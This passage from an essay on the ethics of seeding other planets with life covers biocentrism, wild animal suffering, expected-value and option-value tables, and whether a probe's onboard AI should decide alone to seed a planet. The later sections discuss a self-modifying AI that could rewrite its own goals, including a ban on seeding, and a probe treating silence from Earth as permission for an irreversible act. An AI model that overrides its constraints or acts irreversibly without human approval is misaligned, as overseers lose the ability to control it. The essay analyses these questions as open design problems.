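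People seem to give bacteria little moral weight in everyday life. Gros points out that they kill a few billion when they brush their teeth and feel no guilt. A biocentrist, who holds that all living things have value in themselves, could answer that each bacterium counts for very little and that people may protect their own health. But then a small colony of bacteria on Mars wouldn't count for much either.

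If the lineage matters rather than each microbe, a person can consistently protect alien microbes and still brush their teeth. Brushing doesn't threaten any species, but contaminating another world could destroy the only life ever found that began separately from life on Earth. The same reasoning would protect the last colony of a unique bacterium in an Antarctic lake, so it doesn't depend on distance. Other concerns can outweigh a lineage's value, as with the smallpox virus, whose eradication few people regret.

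This view also weakens Gros's argument that bacterial worlds would be expendable if there were billions of them. If life began separately on each, every one would have a lineage found nowhere else. His better argument is that people may also value what native microbes could one day become. On a planet with little time left, native microbes may never evolve into anything complex, while organisms from Earth might. Someone who values only complex life could then favour replacing the native microbes, but someone who values separate origins could not.

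A few philosophers think even lifeless places deserve respect. Holmes Rolston argues that Jupiter has an integrity of its own, and that valuing only Earth is a kind of chauvinism. Charles Cockell responds that he expects most people, if they had to destroy either a planet with life or one without, to spare the living planet. That preference suggests that life adds value, but not that anyone may alter a barren world to add it.

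### The animals that might evolve

Seeding a barren planet could cause harm even under welfarism, the view that only the wellbeing of creatures that can feel has value in itself. The planet has nobody to hurt, and bacteria feel nothing, but the Genesis project is meant to lead to complex life, which might include animals that can suffer. Tomasik, an essayist on animal suffering, observes that theologians ask why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature, and thinks people should ask the same about any ecosystem they plan to create.

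The worry comes from how most animals reproduce. A bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a season, but in a stable population each pair leaves an average of only two offspring that live to breed. The others starve, fall ill or get eaten. The philosopher Oscar Horta argues that if many of them can feel by the time they die, most animal lives contain little more than suffering.

In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, O'Brien (2022) argues that wild animal suffering is a predictable result of natural selection and would probably occur on a seeded planet too. He also argues, without weighing pleasure against pain, that those who create feeling creatures have duties to them, which the senders of a seeding mission could never fulfil. Children will also suffer in the world they are born into, but parents can feed and comfort them, whereas someone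 who launches a capsule of bacteria can do nothing for an animal that starves a billion years later.

The best reply is that nobody knows whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model which implied that it does. In 2019 he and Zach Groff found an error in the model, and the corrected version doesn't settle the question. Nobody knows when a tadpole begins to feel anything, and a quick death may involve little pain. Evolution on another planet might also never produce animals.

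Another reply is that the objection goes too far, because if it is wrong to create wild animals that will suffer, perhaps people should also wipe out the ones on Earth. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unsigned draft paper, answers this well by noting that a person can think it wrong to conceive a child and then abandon it without thinking it right to kill orphans.

A supporter of seeding could also accept that the animals would suffer but hold that a living galaxy is worth it. Sivula notes that this will not convince anyone already worried about suffering. He thinks better technology could reduce the risk to native life, but he sees no comparable solution for suffering. He concludes that humanity should not seed other planets until researchers understand the problem better.

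### Opposite verdicts from the same facts

Biocentrists and welfarists can agree on everything that might happen and still disagree about whether to launch. The invented figures below describe one mission to one planet, and each person scores the outcomes on their own scale.

| Outcome | Chance | Biocentrist's score | Welfarist's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The microbes die out | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| They survive, but no animals evolve | 28% | +10 | 0 |
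| Animals evolve and mostly live well | 4% | +10 | +100 |
| Animals evolve and mostly suffer | 6% | +10 | −100 |
| The microbes wipe out native microbes | 2% | −10 | 0 |

The expected value of the mission is each score multiplied by its chance, added together:

- Biocentrist: 2.8 + 0.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 = +3.6
- Welfarist: 4 − 6 = −2

The biocentrist would launch and the welfarist would not. Adding the two results to get +1.6 would be a mistake, because a point on one scale doesn't equal a point on the other.

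Evidence about how wild animals feel would matter most to the welfarist, and better telescopes would matter most to the biocentrist. If the chances of good and bad animal lives were swapped, the welfarist's total would be +2 and both would launch. The biocentrist's total wouldn't change. She would turn against the mission only if the chance of wiping out native microbes rose above 20 per cent, assuming the extra risk came out of the 28 per cent.

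### Should people wait?

Once life has spread across a planet, nobody could realistically remove it. A decision not to launch is easier to reverse, because people can still launch later. This is a strong reason to wait when so much is uncertain. The best reply is that people may not get another chance, because civilisation could destroy itself first.

The invented example can be used to test that reply. Suppose that a century of research would reveal whether any animals would live well, and that there is a one in six chance that nobody would be left to launch. The biocentrist's expected value falls by a sixth, from 3.6 to 3. The welfarist would launch only after good news, which has a 40 per cent chance. The mission would then be worth 10 to him, from a 10 per cent chance of animals worth +100. His expected value from waiting is 0.4 × 10 × 5/6, or about 3.3, compared with −2 for launching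 now. Waiting therefore lowers the biocentrist's expected value a little and turns the welfarist's expected loss into a gain. But they would still disagree after bad news, and a century may not be long enough to learn whether the animals would live well.

Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, also conclude that people should wait. Their estimate of the value of seeding starts from the assumption that a mission would be cheap. According to Centauri Dreams, they think that one kilogram of freeze-dried spores in a container would be enough, and that genetic modification might speed up evolution on a suitable planet about a thousandfold.

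Soryl and Sandberg then judge the result by different theories of value. *Be Fruitful and Multiply* (Koberlein, 2025) describes the two kinds of biocentrism they consider. If more life is always better, seeding looks like a duty. If variety matters most, Earth's microbes might reduce it by displacing others, and seeding may be justified only as a last resort to save life from Earth. For a welfarist, the value of the result depends on whether the creatures that evolve have good lives. Sandberg says in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that he and Soryl lean towards opposite sides of the argument between biocentrism and welfarism, but they agree on waiting.

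They also estimate what would be lost by waiting. The universe is expanding at an increasing rate, so about three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach. They calculate that these contain about a billion potentially habitable planets. Only a probe travelling at almost the speed of light could have reached those galaxies, though. The missions that people have proposed are far slower and would go to stars in this galaxy, so delaying them by a century would lose almost nothing, apart from the risk that humanity doesn't last that long.

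Soryl and Sandberg recommend a moratorium on seeding other worlds until people can predict the long-term results well enough to make a decision that holds up under different moral views. They argue for it because both the facts and the values are uncertain, seeding might be irreversible, and there is no international coordination. In one passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, they go further and call for a moratorium on developing the technology. That would be hard to define, because the rockets, lasers and gene laboratories for a seeding mission would have many other uses.

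A moratorium would also have to bind everyone. Sandberg expects that small countries or wealthy individuals will soon be able to afford a mission. If 100 groups could launch one and 99 decided to wait, the remaining group could still seed a planet. A government could refuse to license the launch, but it might not know what was on board, as happened with Beresheet's tardigrades.

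## Should a probe make an irreversible choice without asking Earth?

In the Genesis project, the probe's onboard AI makes the final, irreversible decision to seed a planet. Gros gives two reasons in his 2016 paper. Astronomers have limited means of searching a distant planet for life, and proving that it has none is even harder, so he wants the judgement made at close range. Asking Earth first would also require what he calls a "transgenerational contract", under which people would listen for the probe's report for thousands of years. Given humanity's history of political and social turmoil, he doubts they would keep it. He prefers a craft that can be launched and forgotten, though he wants it to send its findings back "to anybody still listening". He admits that this may seem imprudent today, but thinks it may not in a few decades.

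Gros made his conditions for calling off the seeding stricter over time. In 2016, he wanted the probe to stop if it saw "higher life forms" from orbit, and he left open what it should do about a planet with only primitive microbes. By 2019, he wanted it to stop if it detected any life from orbit. He added that the probe would need rules on how confident it had to be that very sparse life was absent, but he did not suggest a figure.

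### How long would it take to ask?

A probe at a planet 40 light years away would wait 80 years for an answer from Earth. At the speed Gros proposes, about a three-hundredth of the speed of light, it would already have travelled for 12,000 years, so asking would lengthen the mission by less than 1 per cent. The percentage is the same for any target, because both times are proportional to distance.

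Gros himself considers a few millennia negligible on the timescale of evolution, and the seeding alone might take several centuries.

Waiting would put the hardware at some risk, since the mission can last only as long as its components. But if the craft had an even chance of surviving the voyage and kept wearing out at the same average rate, its chance of failing in the extra 80 years would be only about 0.5 per cent.

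Gros's worry that nobody will answer is more serious, because 12,000 years is more than twice as long as people have had writing. But people could send instructions before the probe asked for any. A gram-sized flyby craft travelling at a fifth of the speed of light could leave after the Genesis probe, reach the planet in 200 years and get its data back to Earth 40 years later. If the data showed signs of life, people would have more than 11,000 years to call off the seeding.

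### What if there is no time to wait?

A spacecraft landing on Mars or braking into orbit around another star has to steer itself, but it doesn't usually have to decide at the same time whether to introduce life.

A failing craft is a harder case. If the Genesis probe reached orbit with only enough power for 20 more years, it would have to decide whether to seed the planet before Earth could answer. The emergency would not make seeding any safer, and the probe could still leave the planet alone. A rover with a dying battery beside a possible brine on Mars would face a similar choice. If it doesn't drill, scientists lose a sample but the brine stays clean.

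A probe can have good reason to act without asking Earth when waiting is dangerous. Suppose an orbiter at Jupiter is about to lose control of its engine while its path still crosses Europa's orbit. A final burn could send it safely into Jupiter and end the mission. If the software waits one or two hours for instructions, it may miss the chance to make the burn, and the dead spacecraft might hit Europa centuries later.

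Designers can also make it safer for a probe to do nothing. If a clean Genesis probe carried genetic information instead of living microbes and failed before it made any cells, it would bring very little life to the planet even if it crashed.

### Mistaking a living planet for a barren one

Even with plenty of time, a probe could search a planet, find nothing and still be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten planets of the chosen kind has life. The probe's survey misses half of the living planets and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the barren ones. For 1,000 planets, the results would be:

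| | Survey reports life | Survey finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet has life | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Planet is barren | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

When the survey finds no life, the chance that the planet has life is still 50 ÷ 905, or about 5.5 per cent. If probes seeded every such planet, they would put Earth's microbes on one that already has life about once in 18 attempts.

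False alarms would make probes abandon 45 barren planets, which would waste missions but harm no native life. Eliminating the false alarms would lower the figure only from 5.5 to 5.3 per cent. If the survey missed a tenth of the planets with life instead of half, the figure would fall to about 1.2 per cent.

A second survey with the same error rates would reduce the chance of life from 5.5 to about 3 per cent, but only if its errors were independent of the first survey's. Life deep underground or with an unfamiliar chemistry might go undetected in every survey for the same reason. If 30 of the 100 living planets had such life, no number of repeat surveys could bring the chance below 3 per cent.

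The result also depends heavily on how common life is. If 1 per cent of such planets had life, the same clear survey would leave a chance of life of about 0.5 per cent, and if 30 per cent had life, the chance would be 18 per cent.

*What if we find nothing?* (Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many planets astronomers would have to search to estimate such a figure. About 80 perfect searches that all found nothing would give 99.9 per cent confidence that no more than a tenth of such planets have life. If astronomers thought that a quarter of their sample might be the wrong kind of planet, the 80 searches would count as only 60.

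With only a few searches, the estimate depends largely on what astronomers assume beforehand. They could start by counting Earth as living and Mars and Venus as lifeless, which favours a figure of about 30 per cent. Angerhausen and colleagues think this is probably too optimistic, because people could only have evolved on a planet with life.

A probe would therefore lack some of the best evidence, even though it was the only observer near the planet. During its voyage, astronomers on Earth could study many other planets and learn much more about how common life is. A good decision needs both the probe's observations and what astronomers have learned, so the probe and people on Earth have reason to exchange information.

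The choice also needs a value judgement. With 855 barren planets for every 50 living ones, seeding after one clear survey is worthwhile on average only if harming a living planet is less than about 17 times as bad as seeding a barren one is good. No instrument can measure that ratio, so people would have to choose it.

### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Economists have studied a similar problem on Earth. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a separate paper by Claude Henry showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when one option is irreversible and waiting may teach people more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with a forest that a government could turn into farmland. If the government preserves the forest for now, it can still clear it later, or keep it if it proves unexpectedly valuable, but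 if it clears the forest immediately, it can't use anything it learns afterwards.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the mathematics. For a probe that can either seed a planet or leave it alone, it becomes:

option value = E[max(S, 0)] − max(E[S], 0)

S is the value of seeding the planet, leaving it alone is worth 0, and E means the expected value. In the first term, people learn more before choosing the better action. In the second, they choose using only what they know now. The difference is never negative, because people can always ignore the new information.

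Suppose seeding a barren planet is worth 10 points and seeding a living one costs 100. For the 905 planets where the first survey found nothing, the average results are:

| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Seed now | (855 × 10 − 50 × 100) ÷ 905 | 3.9 |
| Wait for a second, independent survey | (812 × 10 − 25 × 100) ÷ 905 | 6.2 |
| Wait for a perfect test | (855 × 10) ÷ 905 | 9.4 |

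Seeding immediately looks worthwhile, but waiting for a second survey is better, even though that survey still misses half of the planets with life. The option value of waiting is 6.2 − 3.9, or 2.3 points.

Waiting is not always the better choice. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning from the net value of keeping the choice open. A craft that failed while waiting could never seed the planet. In this example, seeding immediately would be better only if the craft had more than about a 37 per cent chance of failing before the second survey was complete. The earlier estimate of the chance of failure during an 80-year wait was about 0.5 per cent.

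*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a precautionary principle that favours accepting some sacrifice to keep things as they are while people gather information. For the Genesis probe, that sacrifice would be small.

The OECD points out that the argument for waiting fails if nobody can learn anything useful. If every method would miss the same underground life, another survey would not help the decision. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate change, which continues while governments postpone action. Waiting could do similar harm in the case of the orbiter drifting towards Europa, but not in the case of a planet that will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years.

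Option value may also matter less than the values people initially assign to the outcomes. The OECD cites research on Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than more basic questions about what the forests were worth. If the loss from harming a living planet were 1,000 points instead of 100, seeding would be a mistake even after the second clear survey.

### How good would the onboard AI have to be?

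*Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), by the engineer Andreas Hein and the science-fiction writer Stephen Baxter, describes four kinds of interstellar probe.

- An **Explorer** carries out a planned mission in a system that astronomers have already studied.
- A **Philosopher** devises its own research and tests its own hypotheses, within limits such as planetary protection.
- A **Founder** builds habitats and may alter a whole planet.
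- An **Ambassador** handles contact with an alien civilisation.

Today's spacecraft essentially wait for orders when they meet something new. Hein and Baxter argue that the light delay would rule this out even for an Explorer. The delay does rule out waiting for orders about steering and repairs, but a probe that has already travelled for 12,000 years could wait for orders about seeding.

They also expect an Explorer's AI to perform poorly in surroundings unlike its training data. Their model assumes that the AI's score falls towards zero as the surroundings become less familiar. This is not an experimental result, and later AI systems may cope better. But it suggests that the AI would be least reliable when it met life unlike any on Earth.

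A Philosopher could adapt by rewriting its own program. One design Hein and Baxter consider, called a Gödel machine, can change any part of its code, including its goals, once it proves that the change would earn a higher reward. They regard the safety of such a system as an unsolved problem. A ban on seeding living planets would offer little protection if the AI could rewrite it, so engineers would need to enforce the ban with a separate lock that the AI couldn't alter.

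The computer might also be too heavy. Hein and Baxter estimated that a spacecraft with as much computing power as a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tonnes in the 2050s. Gros's probe would weigh only several tonnes. The estimate dates from 2018, though, and judging whether a planet has life may not require that much computing power.

### The case for letting the probe decide

A probe in orbit could inspect the planet repeatedly and respond to a surprise immediately, while people on Earth would see only the data it sent. Hein and Baxter suggest narrowing that gap by having the probe send back a detailed "world model" that people could use for experiments and simulations. If the model were accurate, scientists could test their ideas about the planet before they replied. But a model built by the same AI might leave out the evidence the AI had failed to recognise, so the probe should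 send raw measurements too.

A better reason to let the probe decide is that humanity may be extinct by then. A mission to seed planets as insurance against extinction can't depend on approval from Earth. This reason doesn't apply if the mission is only meant to create more life while humanity survives.

However, nobody could test the AI's judgement on a real alien biosphere before launch, and its instructions might quickly go out of date. Gros reversed his advice on some oxygen-rich planets within three years, so a probe launched between his two papers with fixed instructions would have rejected planets that he later preferred.

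Engineers could correct some mistakes during the voyage, but not after the microbes had spread. Hein and Baxter suggest sending updated AI software at the speed of light, much as controllers already update spacecraft. The probe would need a reliable way to reject false updates for thousands of years, and its hardware might deteriorate. They cite Vernor Vinge's story *Long Shot*, in which component failures on a 10,000-year voyage make the onboard AI forget its main mission. A real probe could also arrive with a computer that no longer worked as it had in tests.

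Some people may also object that nobody has the right to consent on behalf of another world. This applies equally to a decision made on Earth, so it counts against seeding rather than against letting an AI decide. But people on Earth could at least debate the decision and explain their reasons. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015), a paper on the intellectual benefits of building starships, asks what moral responsibilities an artificially intelligent probe would have. Even if such a probe could be morally responsible, the people who gave it the power to seed would still have to justify giving it that power.

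### Three possible rules

Mission planners could give a probe one of three rules. The table compares them for a Mars rover whose drill unexpectedly reaches damp salt and a Genesis probe whose survey finds no life.

| Rule | Mars rover | Genesis probe |
|---|---|---|
| Never act alone | Stops, leaves the drill in place and waits for instructions | Reports and waits; seeds only after approval |
| Act alone only to protect the other world | Stops, isolates the drill if that reduces the risk, and reports | Waits for approval to seed, but can cancel the seeding or move to a safer orbit by itself |
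| Act alone within limits set before launch | Keeps drilling if its readings stay within the limits | Seeds if the survey meets an agreed standard, even without a reply |

On Mars, the second rule is usually best. The rover can react immediately to a danger, and people can decide what to do next within a day or so. The third rule avoids that delay but relies on the rover's sensors, which can't easily measure how much of the water in the salt is available to microbes. The third rule would be more useful on a battery-powered Europa lander that had only a few weeks to work.

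The first rule is too strict for emergencies because it would forbid the orbiter at Jupiter from making its last burn without permission. The second rule would allow the burn, as long as planners defined protection by what happens to the other world. A rule that required the software to do nothing in an emergency could leave the spacecraft on course for Europa.

Under the first two rules, the Genesis probe would leave the planet unseeded if nobody answered. Only the third rule could insure against human extinction. It would also move much of the decision back to Earth, because people would have to choose the tests for life, the acceptable chance of error and how long to wait before launch. The probe would then judge whether the planet met their conditions.

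Hein and Baxter propose a similar arrangement for contact with aliens. Before launch, people would publicly debate and agree on a policy to guide the AI. A seeding mission needs such an agreement at least as much, because without one a small team could make a permanent choice for everyone by changing a number in the software.

People could avoid most of the problem by seeding star-forming clouds instead of planets, because the senders could decide on Earth and the probe would have no planet to assess. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) notes that such a mission would also not require the precise navigation needed to reach a single planet.

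### What should the probe do if nobody answers?

A probe that got no reply from Earth could not be sure that humanity was extinct. Suppose there is an even chance that people still exist when the probe reports and, if they do, an even chance that they reply. Out of 100 such missions, 50 would get no answer because humanity had died out, and 25 because people had missed the message or chosen not to answer. After hearing nothing, the probe should put the chance of extinction at two in three, which leaves a one in three chance that it would be acting for living people who had not agreed.

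The probe could repeat its report for 1,000 years before treating silence as permission. This would lengthen the mission by about 8 per cent. At the rate of wear assumed earlier, the probe would have about a 6 per cent chance of failing during the wait. Supporters of seeding could reasonably accept that risk to give any surviving people many more chances to refuse.
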